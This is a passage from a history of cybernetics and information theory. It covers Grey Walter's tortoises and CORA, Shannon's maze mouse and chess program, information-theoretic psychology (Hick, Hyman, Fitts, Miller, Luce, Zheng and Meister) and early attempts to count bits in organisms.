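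The tortoises behaved unexpectedly in front of a mirror. Walter had added a small lamp that lit when the steering motor was running. When a tortoise detected the lamp's reflection, its steering stopped, which turned off the lamp and started the steering again. Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics* quotes his 1950 description of the tortoise "flickering, twittering, and jigging like a clumsy narcissus". He wrote that one might accept this behaviour in an animal as evidence of some self-awareness. He also claimed that the tortoises showed free will, because a tortoise placed between two equal lights went to one and then the other. It did so because its turning eye detected one light before the other, so it never sensed the two as equal.

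In 1996 Holland helped to build two working replicas of a surviving tortoise, one of six that the Burden Neurological Institute, where Walter worked, made in 1951. The replicas show that the design works, though Holland notes in *The Grey Walter Online Archive* that they have modern motors because the originals needed frequent skilled repair. To check particular claims, he used photographs from about 1950 in which a candle on a tortoise's back traces its path through a dark room.

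| What Walter claimed | What the surviving evidence shows |
|---|---|
| It finds a light and enters its hutch | Two photographs show this |
| It settles for moderate light and avoids strong light | The path could also come from repeatedly losing sight of the lamp |
| It ignores lights while dealing with an obstacle | The path fits the claim but does not prove it |
| It chooses between two equal lights | It visits both, but no visible light explains half of the crossing between them |
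| It dances at a mirror | A regular approach and retreat, unlike the dance Walter drew, and probably a response to the candle |
| It recharges itself when its battery runs low | No record of a complete cycle |

Walter devised an ingenious way for the tortoises to recharge themselves. As the battery ran down, the amplifiers weakened, so the bright lamp in the hutch no longer repelled the tortoise and it would go in to the charger. But Walter admitted that most tortoises left to themselves "would perish by the wayside". The lamp set the first hutch on fire, and the replacement had a lamp but no charger. The early BBC film is also poor evidence that the tortoises recharged themselves, since Holland found that the makers had run part of it at double speed and had almost certainly disabled the steering for the final run home. Even so, he concludes that the machines did much of what Walter described.

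Few scientists took the tortoises seriously at the time. Some members of the Ratio Club disliked the publicity, and when Turing and his friend Robin Gandy went to see the tortoises, they found them unresponsive. According to the Science Museum's *Tortoises and Turing*, Gandy joked that Elmer had general paralysis of the insane. Boden, in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, blames the lack of scientific interest on the press coverage and Walter's failure to write a full account of the theory. She also points out that his scheme of a few simple reflexes, some of which override others, matches the one roboticists such as Rodney Brooks adopted in the 1980s.

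### CORA

The tortoises could not learn, but in 1950 Walter built a circuit that could, the Conditioned Reflex Analogue, or CORA. It modelled the experiments of the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs salivated at the sound of a bell that had regularly come before food. CORA received two signals, such as a whistle and a flash of light, and at first only the flash produced a response. Each time the flash closely followed the whistle, the circuit added to a stored total. When the total passed a threshold, the circuit started an electrical oscillation that slowly died away, and during the oscillation the whistle alone produced the response. The association faded without an occasional reminder, as it does in dogs.

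A tortoise with CORA and a microphone could learn to approach when it heard a whistle, or to back away if the whistle had usually come before a collision. In practice CORA was a box on a workbench. Boden says that Walter connected it to the circuits of a moving tortoise but never built it into one, and CORA attracted much less attention than Elmer and Elsie.

Walter chose in advance which signals CORA could associate, so CORA did not model how an animal learns which of the many sights and sounds before a meal predict the meal.

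### Shannon's maze-solving mouse

Shannon built his first maze machine in about 1950, with a metal finger that felt its way through the passages. In the famous version, named Theseus after the Greek hero of the labyrinth, an electromagnet beneath the floor pulled a small wheeled mouse with a magnet inside. The maze had 25 squares, and according to MIT Technology Review's *Mighty mouse*, Shannon could rearrange its metal walls.

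Telephone relays under the floor recorded the direction in which the mouse had last left each square. Storing one of four directions takes two bits, so the memory for all 25 squares came to 50 bits. On its first run, which took about two minutes, the mouse tried the exits of each square in turn until it found one that wasn't blocked by a wall. On the second run, it followed the recorded directions and reached the goal in 12 to 15 seconds, according to 1952 press material reproduced on the website Cyberneticzoo.

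The second run avoided every dead end and detour, although the machine never analysed the route. Suppose the mouse left square A for the last time at move 40 and went to square B. It was in B after that, so it left B for the last time at move 41 or later. Each recorded direction therefore leads to a square with a later last departure, so the path never repeats a square and must end at the goal. The mouse could also start from any other square it had visited. From a square it had never visited, it explored until it reached one it had visited. The route was not always the shortest, because the mouse had not tried every passage.

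If Shannon moved a wall, the mouse bumped into it, tried other exits and recorded the new direction, but kept its old records for the rest of the maze. This mix of old and new records could trap it. Suppose squares A, B, C and D form a block, and the route to the goal runs from A to B to C and out. A new wall blocks the way out of C, so the mouse goes to D instead. If the old record for D points to A, the mouse will circle the block for ever. Shannon told the Macy group that he had added an "antineurotic" circuit, which counted moves and sent the machine back to exploring when there were too many. In a maze of 25 squares, a route that never repeats a square takes at most 24 moves, so a longer run must contain a loop.

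Theseus illustrates Ashby's argument about parts. Suppose that only one route of ten moves leads to the goal. A machine that set all the directions at random, tested them and started again after each failure would succeed about once in a million (4¹⁰) attempts. At twelve seconds per attempt, it would take about five months. Theseus needed two minutes because it learned one square at a time and kept the results.

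The learning took place in the relays under the maze floor, not in the mouse. *Shannon's Mouse* compares the relays to a computer's memory and processor, and the mouse to the cursor on its screen. An identical mouse put in its place would run straight to the goal, while the original mouse, moved to another such maze, would have no memory of the route. The system can still serve as a model of an animal, since a rat's legs do not remember a maze either. Ashby argued that the boundary between an animal and its surroundings depends on the question being asked, and that even muscles and bones count as environment from the standpoint of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. On that view the relays stand for Theseus's brain, even though they are outside its body.

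### Shannon on chess and automata

Ashby wrote that his aim was "simply to copy the living brain", faults included. Shannon, by contrast, wrote in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that a machine's strategy should suit its abilities. Computers were fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns, so he thought they should rely more than people do on calculation.

Shannon's chess program would give each position a score, counting 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for weak pawns and freedom of movement. It would then assume that the opponent always makes the best reply. Suppose one move allows replies scoring +3 or −2 for the program, and another allows replies scoring +1 or 0. The program would choose the second move, because its worst result is 0 and the first move's is −2.

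A perfect chess player would have to calculate to the end of the game. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves at each turn, which gives roughly a thousand possibilities for every move and reply, and 10¹²⁰ for a game of forty moves. Looking three moves ahead for each side produces a billion positions, which would take about a quarter of an hour to examine at a million positions a second. He therefore proposed a second kind of program that would follow only promising lines, as strong players do. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, combined fast calculation with a deeper search of selected lines.

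Shannon thought that a good chess program would force people either to accept that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking, but he did not say which they should do.

Shannon returned to the comparison in his 1953 survey *Computers and Automata*, which begins with Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, a satire in which machines evolve into higher forms. He covered Turing's work, the homeostat and the tortoises, and remarked that people had compared the brain with computers perhaps too enthusiastically. The brain has about a million times as many active elements as the largest computers of the time. Its local wiring looks partly random, while one wrong connection can disable a computer. It works for decades although its cells are probably no more reliable than a computer's parts. It also organises itself, and the senses and muscles connected to it are far better than any machine's.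 Shannon treated these differences as problems for engineers and asked, for example, whether anyone could build a machine that repairs itself.

### What a working model can show

The homeostat could recover from a reversed connection, and the tortoise could choose between equal attractions, which refuted any claim that only living things could do these things. Walter wrote in his notes that, whatever human choice may be, the mere ability to choose does not depend on any mysterious power.

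A machine can behave like an animal without working the same way. Walter had noted that an observer cannot tell by watching whether cell A drives cell B or the reverse, and has to interfere with the creature to find out. McCulloch and Pitts had proved a similar point in 1943, that many different nerve nets can produce the same behaviour.

Ashby tried to address this by comparing failures as well as successes. Neither a homeostat nor an animal can avoid a danger that strikes without warning. He cited a pike that kept hitting a sheet of glass as it chased minnows. But anything that learns by trial and error will fail against a danger it cannot detect, so this similarity is little evidence about the mechanism inside.

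Surgical experiments gave a better test of Ashby's principle. Monkeys recover after a surgeon crosses the nerves or muscles of an arm or eye, and Ashby supposed that the brain changes its connections until the movements work again. The neurobiologist Roger Sperry, who had done some of these experiments, also turned the eyes of newts and frogs upside down in the 1940s. The animals struck in the wrong direction for food and never corrected the mistake. An ultrastable animal would have kept changing its connections until it could catch food. Ashby's principle may still hold for some parts of some brains, but a theory of a particular animal has to specify which connections can change.

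In 1946 Turing advised Ashby to simulate his theory on the ACE, a computer Turing was designing, instead of building a special machine. A simulation would have been easier to alter, but no version of the ACE ran until 1950. The designers also discovered effects they had not planned by building hardware, such as the tortoise's response to its own lamp.

The models also helped to distinguish between kinds of experiment on real animals. In Pavlov's method, the experimenter decides in advance when the food will come, regardless of what the dog does. In training by reward or punishment, the animal's action affects what happens next, so trainer and animal form a feedback loop. Ashby showed that the difference lies in the set-up of the experiment. He cited work by Elmer Culler and colleagues, who repeatedly sounded a tone and gave a dog a shock to the leg, until the tone alone made it struggle and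 pull the leg back. They then changed one rule, giving the shock only if the dog did not raise its foot. The struggling soon gave way to a single precise movement of the leg.

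## The human being as a communication channel in psychology

While Ashby and Walter built machines that behaved like animals, experimental psychologists began to measure people as engineers measured telephone lines. Shannon's theory describes a channel by comparing what goes in with what comes out. A psychologist can treat a lamp or a tone as the input and a person's response as the output, and calculate how many bits the person transmits. The person's mistakes reduce that number, as noise does on a telephone line.

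Much of this work had a military use. In 1950 the Cambridge psychologist W. E. Hick and John Bates, the founder of the Ratio Club, wrote a report for the British Ministry of Supply on human operators of control mechanisms. The US Air Force paid for several of the American experiments. By measuring in bits, these researchers could compare dials, keys and levers in one unit instead of in inches, pounds and decibels.

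### Reaction time and the number of choices

People react more slowly when more things might happen. The German psychologist Julius Merkel had measured this in 1885, using ten numerals and a key for each finger. With one possible numeral his subjects took 187 milliseconds to press the key, and with ten they took 622, but each added numeral made less difference than the one before. In *On the Rate of Gain of Information* (1952), Hick showed that Merkel's times fit the formula

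reaction time = *b* × log₂(*n* + 1),

where *n* is the number of possible signals and *b* is a constant. He added the 1 because a person who is waiting for a signal also has to decide whether one has come at all.

| Possible signals | Merkel's average time, milliseconds | log₂(*n* + 1) | Time divided by the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 187 | 1.00 | 187 |
| 2 | 316 | 1.58 | 199 |
| 4 | 434 | 2.32 | 187 |
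| 7 | 570 | 3.00 | 190 |
| 10 | 622 | 3.46 | 180 |

If the formula were exact, the last column would be the same in every row. It stays close to 188, so each bit took a little under a fifth of a second, a rate of about 5.3 bits per second.

Hick then ran his own experiment with ten small lamps and ten keys. A lamp came on every few seconds in random order, and the subject pressed the matching key. He was his own main subject, and one other person took part. His reaction times were shorter than Merkel's but followed the same kind of curve. He also tried hurrying, which made him press wrong keys. When he counted only the information his answers conveyed, the hurried times fell close to the curve for careful ones. A person could apparently trade accuracy for speed at a fixed rate, as expected of a channel with limited capacity.

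The curve fits at least two explanations. People may find the right key by repeatedly halving the possibilities, with each halving taking the same time. Alternatively, the brain may compare the signal with all the possibilities at once, with each comparison taking a random time, and the person may wait for the slowest. The average wait then also grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ashby's calculation for the homeostat had the same form, since a thousand variables that settle independently need only about 11 seconds.

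Hick had varied only the number of signals. In *Stimulus Information as a Determinant of Reaction Time* (1953), Ray Hyman, a student at Johns Hopkins University, asked whether the number mattered in itself or only because it changed the uncertainty. His four subjects watched a panel of lights and called out a one-syllable name for the one that came on. He changed the uncertainty in three ways.

- He used from one to eight equally likely lights, which gives from 0 to 3 bits.
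- He made some lights more frequent than others. If one of four lights comes on 13 times in 16 and the others once each, the entropy is 0.99 bits, almost the same as for two equally likely lights.
- He made the order partly predictable. If two lights are equally frequent overall but the last one repeats nine times in ten, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47.

When Hyman plotted each subject's average reaction times against entropy, the times from all three experiments lay close to a single straight line. One subject took roughly 200 milliseconds plus 150 for each bit. Hyman's results were stronger evidence for Shannon's measure than Hick's had been, because the number of lights could not explain the results of the second and third experiments.

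The line fitted the average reaction times but not the times for individual lights. In the example with four lights, the common light carries 0.3 bits and each rare one carries 4, so the line predicts that the subject just mentioned will take about 245 milliseconds to respond to the common light and 800 to a rare one. Hyman noticed that his subjects were slower than predicted for common lights and faster for rare ones.

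Other psychologists soon found conditions in which the curve was nearly flat. In 1959 J. A. Leonard had people rest their fingers on keys and press whichever key vibrated. Their reaction times hardly increased as the number of choices rose from two to eight. In the same year G. H. Mowbray and M. V. Rhoades reported that one person, after tens of thousands of practice trials, responded as quickly to four signals as to two. Later experiments varied the uncertainty of signals and of responses separately, and found that when people name what they see, most of the effect comes from uncertainty about the response. The number of milliseconds per bit therefore depends on how natural and familiar the link between signal and response is, whereas the capacity of a telephone line does not change with practice.

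### Fitts's tapping experiment

*The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System* (Fitts, 1954) applied the same approach to movement. People cannot repeat a movement exactly, and Fitts treated this variation as noise. He proposed that the arm has a fixed information capacity, so moving farther or more precisely takes more time.

Sixteen right-handed male students tapped two metal plates alternately with a stylus for 15 seconds, as fast as they could without missing. The plates were between a quarter of an inch and two inches wide, and their centres were between 2 and 16 inches apart. Strips on either side of each plate recorded misses, which came to 1.2 per cent of taps. Fitts defined the difficulty of a movement as

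difficulty = log₂(2*A* / *W*) bits,

where *A* is the distance between the centres of the plates and *W* is the width of a plate.

For plates one inch wide and eight inches apart, the difficulty is log₂(16), or 4 bits. The students averaged 0.357 seconds per tap, so they produced 4 / 0.357 = 11.2 bits per second. Moving the plates to 16 inches apart adds one bit, and so does halving their width. These two quite different changes added nearly the same time per tap, 0.124 and 0.112 seconds respectively.

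| Distance, inches | Target width, inches | Difficulty, bits | Time per tap, seconds | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.180 | 5.6 |
| 2 | ¼ | 4 | 0.392 | 10.2 |
| 4 | ½ | 4 | 0.372 | 10.8 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 0.357 | 11.2 |
| 16 | 2 | 4 | 0.388 | 10.3 |
| 8 | ½ | 5 | 0.469 | 10.7 |
| 16 | 1 | 5 | 0.481 | 10.4 |
| 16 | ¼ | 7 | 0.731 | 9.6 |

The four movements rated at 4 bits took nearly the same time, although the longest was eight times the length of the shortest. Fitts found similar rates when 16 other men moved washers from one peg to another (7.5 to 10.4 bits per second) and when ten men and ten women moved pins between holes (8.9 to 12.6 bits per second).

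Fitts also repeated the tapping with a stylus that weighed a pound instead of an ounce. The heavier stylus slowed the students by at most 12 per cent. He inferred that the limit lies more in the nervous system's control of the movement than in the muscles. The order of the tests slightly favoured his theory, because everybody used the heavy stylus on the second day, after practising with the light one.

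The rate was only roughly constant. The easiest movement, between touching plates, gave half the usual rate. Each extra bit added about 0.03 seconds to the movement time at the easy end of the scale and 0.14 seconds at the hard end. A straight line fitted to all 16 conditions gives a time of about 0.013 seconds plus 0.095 seconds per bit. Psychologists now usually write Fitts's law as a line of this kind, with a starting value and a slope.

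Fitts also used bits in an unusual sense. Shannon's measure depends on what the sender could have chosen, but a student tapping two plates in turn has no choice to make. Fitts instead measured how precisely the movement must pick out a one-inch target from a 16-inch range. He called his choice of range arbitrary. If he had used *A* in place of 2*A*, every movement would have been rated one bit easier, and the worked example would have given 8.4 bits per second. The formula is far more reliable for predicting which of two movements will take longer, and by how much, than for measuring the capacity of an arm.

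Wiener's concept of feedback also leads to this formula. A hand that starts eight inches from the centre of a one-inch target has to come within half an inch of it. If each correction halves the remaining distance, the hand needs four corrections (to 4, 2, 1 and ½ inches), which equals log₂(2*A*/*W*). In 1963 the British researchers E. R. F. W. Crossman and P. J. Goodeve derived Fitts's law from a model of repeated correction. The eye could not guide four corrections in 0.357 seconds, but two larger ones would also reach the target, and the logarithm appears whatever constant fraction each correction removes. Fitts himself had included the feedback loops through the eye and the limbs in his definition of the motor system. This account explains the logarithm by the constant proportion in which the error shrinks, without assuming that the arm transmits messages.

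### Judging one thing at a time

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), by the Harvard psychologist George Miller, became the best-known work on the human being as a communication channel. Miller first prepared it for a meeting in April 1955 as a review of other people's experiments. The first half of the paper covers how many values of a single quality, such as pitch, people can tell apart when they hear or see one example at a time.

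Irwin Pollack had played listeners sets of 2 to 14 tones, spaced from 100 to 8,000 cycles per second, and asked them to identify each tone by number. They never confused two or three tones, rarely confused four, and often confused five or more. A choice among 14 tones carries 3.8 bits of information. The listener's answer left about 1.3 bits of uncertainty about which tone Pollack had played, so it conveyed 2.5 bits. Shannon used the same subtraction for a noisy line. Adding more tones did not raise the figure, and Miller took 2.5 bits to be the listener's channel capacity for pitch, equivalent to identifying about six tones without error.

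Widening or narrowing the range of pitches by a factor of 20 made little difference. A listener who could identify five high tones in one session and five low ones in another could not identify all ten together. Miller reported similar limits of 2.3 bits for loudness, 1.9 for the saltiness of water, and 3.25 for the position of a pointer on a line. Across all the qualities he reviewed, the limits ranged from 1.6 to 3.9 bits and averaged 2.6, or six or seven categories. He set aside musicians with absolute pitch, who can name 50 or 60 tones, and admitted that he could not explain them.

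People recognise thousands of faces and words. Miller argued that they can do this because faces and words differ in many ways at once, and experiments with stimuli that varied in two qualities partly supported him.

| What people judged | Capacity if the two judgments simply added, bits | Capacity measured, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Height and sideways position of a dot in a square | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| Saltiness and sweetness | 3.8 | 2.3 |
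| Pitch and loudness | 4.8 | 3.1 |

Each added quality increases the information a listener can convey, but by less than that quality would convey alone. Pollack and a colleague varied six qualities of a sound, with five values of each, for 15,625 different sounds. Listeners conveyed 7.2 bits, equivalent to telling apart about 150 categories. Miller remarked that an animal in a changing world does better to know a little about many things than a great deal about one.

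### Bits and chunks

The number seven also appears in tests of memory, where people can repeat back about seven random digits after hearing them once. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so seven carry about 23, and Miller at first supposed that immediate memory, like the judgment of tones, is limited to a fixed amount of information. If so, people should remember 23 binary digits, which carry one bit each, but only two or three words drawn from a list of a thousand, which carry about 10 bits each.

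J. R. M. Hayes read lists aloud at one item per second to find out.

| Material | Bits per item | Items predicted, if memory holds 23 bits | Items recalled, roughly | Bits recalled, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits | 1 | 23 | 9 | 9 |
| Decimal digits | 3.3 | 7 | 7 | 23 |
| Words from a list of 1,000 | 10 | 2 or 3 | 5 | 50 |

The theory that immediate memory holds a constant amount of information was wrong. The number of items changed by less than half while the number of bits rose more than fivefold, and Pollack got essentially the same result in a more elaborate experiment. Miller called the items *chunks*, units that a person has learned to treat as one thing. Immediate memory holds a certain number of chunks, almost regardless of how many bits each contains. Someone learning Morse code first hears each dot and dash as a chunk, then whole letters, and eventually words and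 phrases.

Sidney Smith showed how much learning can increase the number of digits a person remembers. Someone who has learned to name each group of three binary digits, from 000 as "0" and 001 as "1" up to 111 as "7", can remember the 18 digits 101000100111001110 as 5, 0, 4, 7, 1, 6. Smith taught such schemes to 20 people in five or ten minutes, and all of them improved, though by less than he had hoped. He then drilled himself until the translation became almost automatic. With groups of three, he could remember 12 of the new digits, or 36 binary digits, and with larger groups about 40 binary digits.

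This result weakened the case for measuring memory in bits. Random binary digits have no redundancy, so no code can shorten them, and Smith's 36 digits contained 36 bits before and after he renamed them. Yet he remembered several times as much by renaming them. Attneave and Barlow described perception as the removal of redundancy, but that could not explain Smith's improvement because the digits had none. To predict what someone will remember, a psychologist has to know what that person has already learned, which the number of bits in the list does not measure.

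Unlike the bit, the chunk predicted the results of memory experiments, but it was a much vaguer unit. Miller pointed out that five remembered words are also about fifteen speech sounds, and that he had only intuition to justify counting the words. Psychologists often identify a person's chunks from what the person recalls, which makes the theory hard to refute. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the true limit is nearer four chunks when the experiment prevents people from grouping or rehearsing the items.

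Miller still thought that absolute judgment has a limit in bits. He called information theory a yardstick for calibrating materials and performance, and expected it to help in the study of learning. He suspected that the appearance of the number seven in both judgment and memory was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

### Shannon's warning

In 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the information theorists' group in the Institute of Radio Engineers, asked in its journal whether members should extend their interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics. Shannon (1956) answered in *The Bandwagon*, a single page published in the same month as Miller's paper. He wrote that information theory had perhaps grown "to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments", and that scientists in many fields were using it partly because of its publicity and its links with fashionable subjects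 such as cybernetics. He feared that this "somewhat artificial prosperity" could collapse overnight once people realised that a few exciting words do not solve every problem.

Shannon believed that many concepts from information theory would prove useful to psychologists, and he found some results already promising. But he argued that the core of the theory is a branch of mathematics, and that translating its words into another field proves nothing about that field. Whether a human being sometimes behaves like an ideal decoder has to be established by experiment, under many different conditions. Shannon was as firm with his own colleagues, whom he asked to publish fewer and better papers.

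Hick, Hyman, Fitts and Miller had done what Shannon asked, since each used the vocabulary of information theory to make a prediction that experiments could disprove. Miller's prediction about memory turned out to be wrong. Shannon's complaint applies better to writers who described a conversation or a company as a noisy channel without measuring anything.

### Luce's explanation of the decline

In the early 1950s the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce attended a crowded weekly seminar on information theory at MIT. He recalled in 2003 that many people felt they had uncovered a very deep truth about the mind. By then, little of information theory remained in psychological theory except the word *bit*, although the mathematics was flourishing in engineering, physics, statistics and biology.

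Luce accepted an argument from the British psychologist Donald Laming that the limit found in a psychological experiment need not be a capacity in Shannon's sense. Shannon's theorem about capacity concerns long strings of signals that the sender encodes together. A psychologist usually presents one signal and wants an answer at once, so the person cannot use an efficient code.

Luce thought a second reason more important. Shannon's theory treats the possible messages as a set whose members are interchangeable. This suits a telephone engineer, who doesn't care what the messages are, but the stimuli that psychologists use are related to one another. For example, two listeners might each hear eight equally likely tones. One can't tell neighbouring tones apart, so she confuses the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. The other confuses the first with the fifth, the second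 with the sixth, and so on. Both convey 2 of the 3 bits, although the first listener has ordinary hearing with poor resolution and the second's errors would be physiologically very surprising.

Luce also had evidence. He and his colleagues had found that a listener's judgment of a tone depends strongly on the previous judgment when the two tones are close in loudness or pitch, and hardly at all when they are far apart. He made an exception for experiments with only two possible stimuli, because the relations between stimuli matter little there. Psychologists have long studied such cases with another theory, signal detection, which separates an observer's ability to sense a faint signal from the observer's willingness to report one.

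This objection is strongest against the experiments on pitch and loudness. It is weaker against Fitts's law, whose formula includes distances and widths and so accounts for how the targets lie in relation to each other. That may be part of why the law has lasted so well.

Laming had done more than anyone to build a theory of reaction time on Shannon's measure, in a 1968 book, but he later wrote that further unpublished results showed the idea to be hopeless. According to the abstract of the critique *Statistical Information and Uncertainty*, psychologists stopped treating the human operator as an ideal channel long ago, though the idea still has some lessons for them. *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain*, the announcement of a workshop on models of decision making, adds that it is hard to measure how uncertain people feel and to connect uncertainty with how much the outcomes matter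 to them. For example, a lamp that means "fire" carries the same number of bits as one that means "lunch" if the two are equally likely.

### What survived

Hick's and Fitts's laws remained in use after the theory behind them fell out of favour. Screen designers use Fitts's law to choose the size and position of buttons, and an international standard for testing pointing devices relies on it. Hick's law can help them design menus. By his formula, one choice among eight familiar commands takes log₂ 9, or 3.2 units of time, while three successive choices between two take 3 × 1.58, or 4.8 units. At Merkel's speed that is about 0.6 seconds against 0.9, so a single broad menu is faster than three narrow ones. The calculation assumes that the user knows the commands by heart. Someone who has to read down the list needs time in proportion to its length.

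The idea that people have a limited capacity also survived, though it was no longer measured in bits. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent played three digits to a person's left ear and, simultaneously, three others to the right. At two digits per second in each ear, people usually repeated all the digits from one ear and then all those from the other, instead of in the order they arrived. In *Perception and Communication* (1958), Broadbent explained this with a filter that admits one stream at a time to a channel of limited capacity, while the other waits briefly in a store. He borrowed the engineers' diagram more than their mathematics. Xiong and Proctor note how closely the later flow charts of human information processing resemble Shannon's five-part diagram. Luce observed, more critically, that the word "information" had passed almost seamlessly into "information-processing models",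 in which Shannon's theory plays no part.

### Ten bits per second

Seventy years after Fitts, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology revived the attempt to measure human capacity in bits. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected measurements of many activities, including the old experiments on choice and aiming, and concluded that people act at about 10 bits per second, while their senses take in about a billion.

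A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Shannon found that English carries roughly one bit per character when the reader knows what came before, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister also calculated a rate for solving a Rubik's Cube blindfolded. According to The Transmitter, the American teenager Tommy Cherry did this in 12.78 seconds in January 2023. The cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, which is 65 bits, so his rate was 5 bits per second over the whole attempt. Zheng and Meister counted only the five or six seconds he spent looking at the cube, which gives about 12 bits per second. Meister told The New York Times (2024) that their estimate was a counterweight to hyperbole about the brain, and that "we are incredibly slow".

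Ten bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and some figures are well above it. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated that speech carries about 39 bits per second, averaged over 17 languages. Matt Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* uses the same evidence to put the limit below 50 bits per second. Angle's company makes brain implants and has an interest in the answer. The figures differ partly because Coupé's group took only the previous syllable into account, whereas Shannon's estimate of one bit per character assumes a reader who knows the last hundred characters. Someone speaking English at 150 words a minute would produce about 12.5 bits per second by Shannon's figure.

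In 2025 the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *Nature Neuroscience* with *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. They objected that the estimate rests on deliberate tasks and leaves out the control of the body, which is continuous and mostly happens without attention. A typist, for example, also sits upright, breathes and adjusts the force of every finger. The criticism is fair when applied to claims about the brain as a whole, but less so when applied to claims about how fast people can express decisions.

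*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains that the figure measures how much uncertainty about the result of a task a person can remove in a second. In typing, pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes does not.

The figure of a billion bits per second for the senses is counted differently, because it includes every difference the receptors can register, whether or not it matters to what the person is doing. Counting the path and force of each finger would raise the typist's output far above 10 bits per second, and counting only what a copy typist needs from the page would lower the input to about 10. The ratio of a hundred million therefore compares unlike quantities, and much of it reflects the choice of what to count. This leaves a smaller puzzle,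 which Zheng and Meister also raise, of why a person can attend to only one demanding task at a time when a brain has billions of cells and, by MacKay and McCulloch's calculation, a single nerve link could carry hundreds of bits per second.

More electrodes can make a brain implant more accurate and let a paralysed person write at an ordinary speed, but they will not make anyone compose sentences faster. Zheng and Meister have suggested, half in jest, that typing through an implant with a very large number of channels might convey about as much per second as a phone call.

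## Information and feedback in the living cell

While psychologists were measuring people in bits, some biologists tried to do the same for cells. The bit proved a poor measure of an organism, and molecular biologists defined "information" in their own way. Biologists had more success with feedback, which they also borrowed. By 1956 biochemists had found feedback loops in bacteria that they could study in a test tube.

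### Schrödinger's code-script

In *What is Life?* (1944) the physicist Erwin Schrödinger asked how something as small as a chromosome, a thread in the cell that carries genes, could determine the form of a whole animal. He proposed that the hereditary material is an "aperiodic crystal", a solid whose atoms keep a fixed order that does not repeat. An ordinary crystal repeats one pattern, so a description of one unit describes the whole, but an aperiodic crystal can differ from place to place. Schrödinger called its arrangement a "code-script". He pointed out that Morse code makes 30 signs from dots and dashes in groups of up to four (2 + 4 + 8 + 16), so a molecule with only a few kinds of parts could hold many instructions.

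Schrödinger had no new data and wrote before Shannon and Wiener had published their theories, but *The power of theory in the life sciences* describes his influence on a generation of physicists who moved into biology, including Francis Crick.

Schrödinger also wrote that chromosomes are both "law code and executive power". In an interview for Web of Stories, the biologist Sydney Brenner criticised this passage because chromosomes describe the organism but do not build it. A chromosome holds the instructions for making enzymes, and the enzymes do the building. Von Neumann had separated the two jobs in a 1948 lecture on machines that reproduce themselves. His imaginary machine has a tape of instructions, a constructor that follows them, and a copier that duplicates the tape without following it. Cells likewise both follow and copy the instructions in DNA, the material of the genes. *Bacteria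 as computers making computers* notes that a cell copies DNA whatever its sequence means, so Shannon's theory, which ignores meaning, suits the copying well.

### Counting the bits in an organism

Shannon worked on genetics before he worked on information. His doctoral thesis of 1940 gave a formula for how combinations of inherited traits spread through a population that mates at random. According to *Information Theory, Living Systems, and Communication Engineering*, nobody noticed it, perhaps because he never published it. Shannon did not measure organisms in bits himself, but others did.

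Henry Quastler, a doctor who had become an expert on radiation, organised a meeting on information theory in biology at the University of Illinois in 1952 and published its papers the next year. The introduction, reprinted in Information Philosopher's *Information Theory in Biology*, names Wiener, Shannon and Schrödinger as sources and describes the counting of control elements as the first stage of a cybernetics of the cell. It also claims that a man and a bacterium are close in complexity, because they differ far less from each other than a bacterium does from a giant computer.

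Quastler and the physicist Sidney Dancoff made the boldest estimates. In a 1955 review for *Physics Today*, Hoffman reported their figure for the essential information in a germ cell as ten million printed pages. At 2,500 characters a page and 4.75 bits a character, that is about 10¹¹ bits. The table lists this figure with their other estimates, a 1955 calculation by Morowitz, and the capacity of DNA by modern counts of its length.

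| What the estimate counts | Bits |
|---|---|
| Every atom in a human body (Dancoff and Quastler) | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Every molecule in a human body (Dancoff and Quastler) | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Essential information in a human germ cell (Dancoff and Quastler) | about 10¹¹ |
| Order in a bacterial cell (Morowitz) | 4.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| One set of human DNA, at 2 bits for each of 3.1 billion places | 6 × 10⁹ |
| DNA of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, at 2 bits for each of 4.6 million places | 9 × 10⁶ |

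The figures for a human being differ by a factor of about three billion billion, mainly because they measure different things. A paper in the same volume by the chemist Henry Linschitz, which Information Philosopher also reprints, shows how the largest numbers arise. Linschitz calculated that a substance's physical entropy, in calories per degree per mole, divided by 1.377, gives the number of bits needed to specify the exact state of each molecule. For water at room temperature this is about 12 bits. An adult contains some 42 kilograms of water, or 1.4 × 10²⁷ molecules, so the water alone accounts for 1.7 × 10²⁸ bits, the same as 42 kilograms of water in a tub.

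Counting the information in the whole body also counts repetitions. Nearly every cell carries the same DNA, and by Shannon's reasoning a second copy of a known message adds no information. To get a useful number, a biologist first has to decide which differences matter to the organism, and the theory provides no way to decide. Dancoff and Quastler knew their work was rough. They put the essential complexity of a cell, and of a man, between 10⁵ and 10¹² bits, and called this "better than no estimate at all".

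### From a joke to a definition

On 18 April 1953 *Nature* published a letter, *Terminology in bacterial genetics*, in which Boris Ephrussi, Urs Leupold, James Watson and Jean Weigle complained of a "rather chaotic growth in technical vocabulary". They proposed replacing several terms for the ways bacteria acquire new traits with one, "inter-bacterial information", which they said recognised the possible future importance of cybernetics among bacteria. The letter was a joke about jargon, but it shows that geneticists already found "information" and "cybernetics" fashionable enough to mock.

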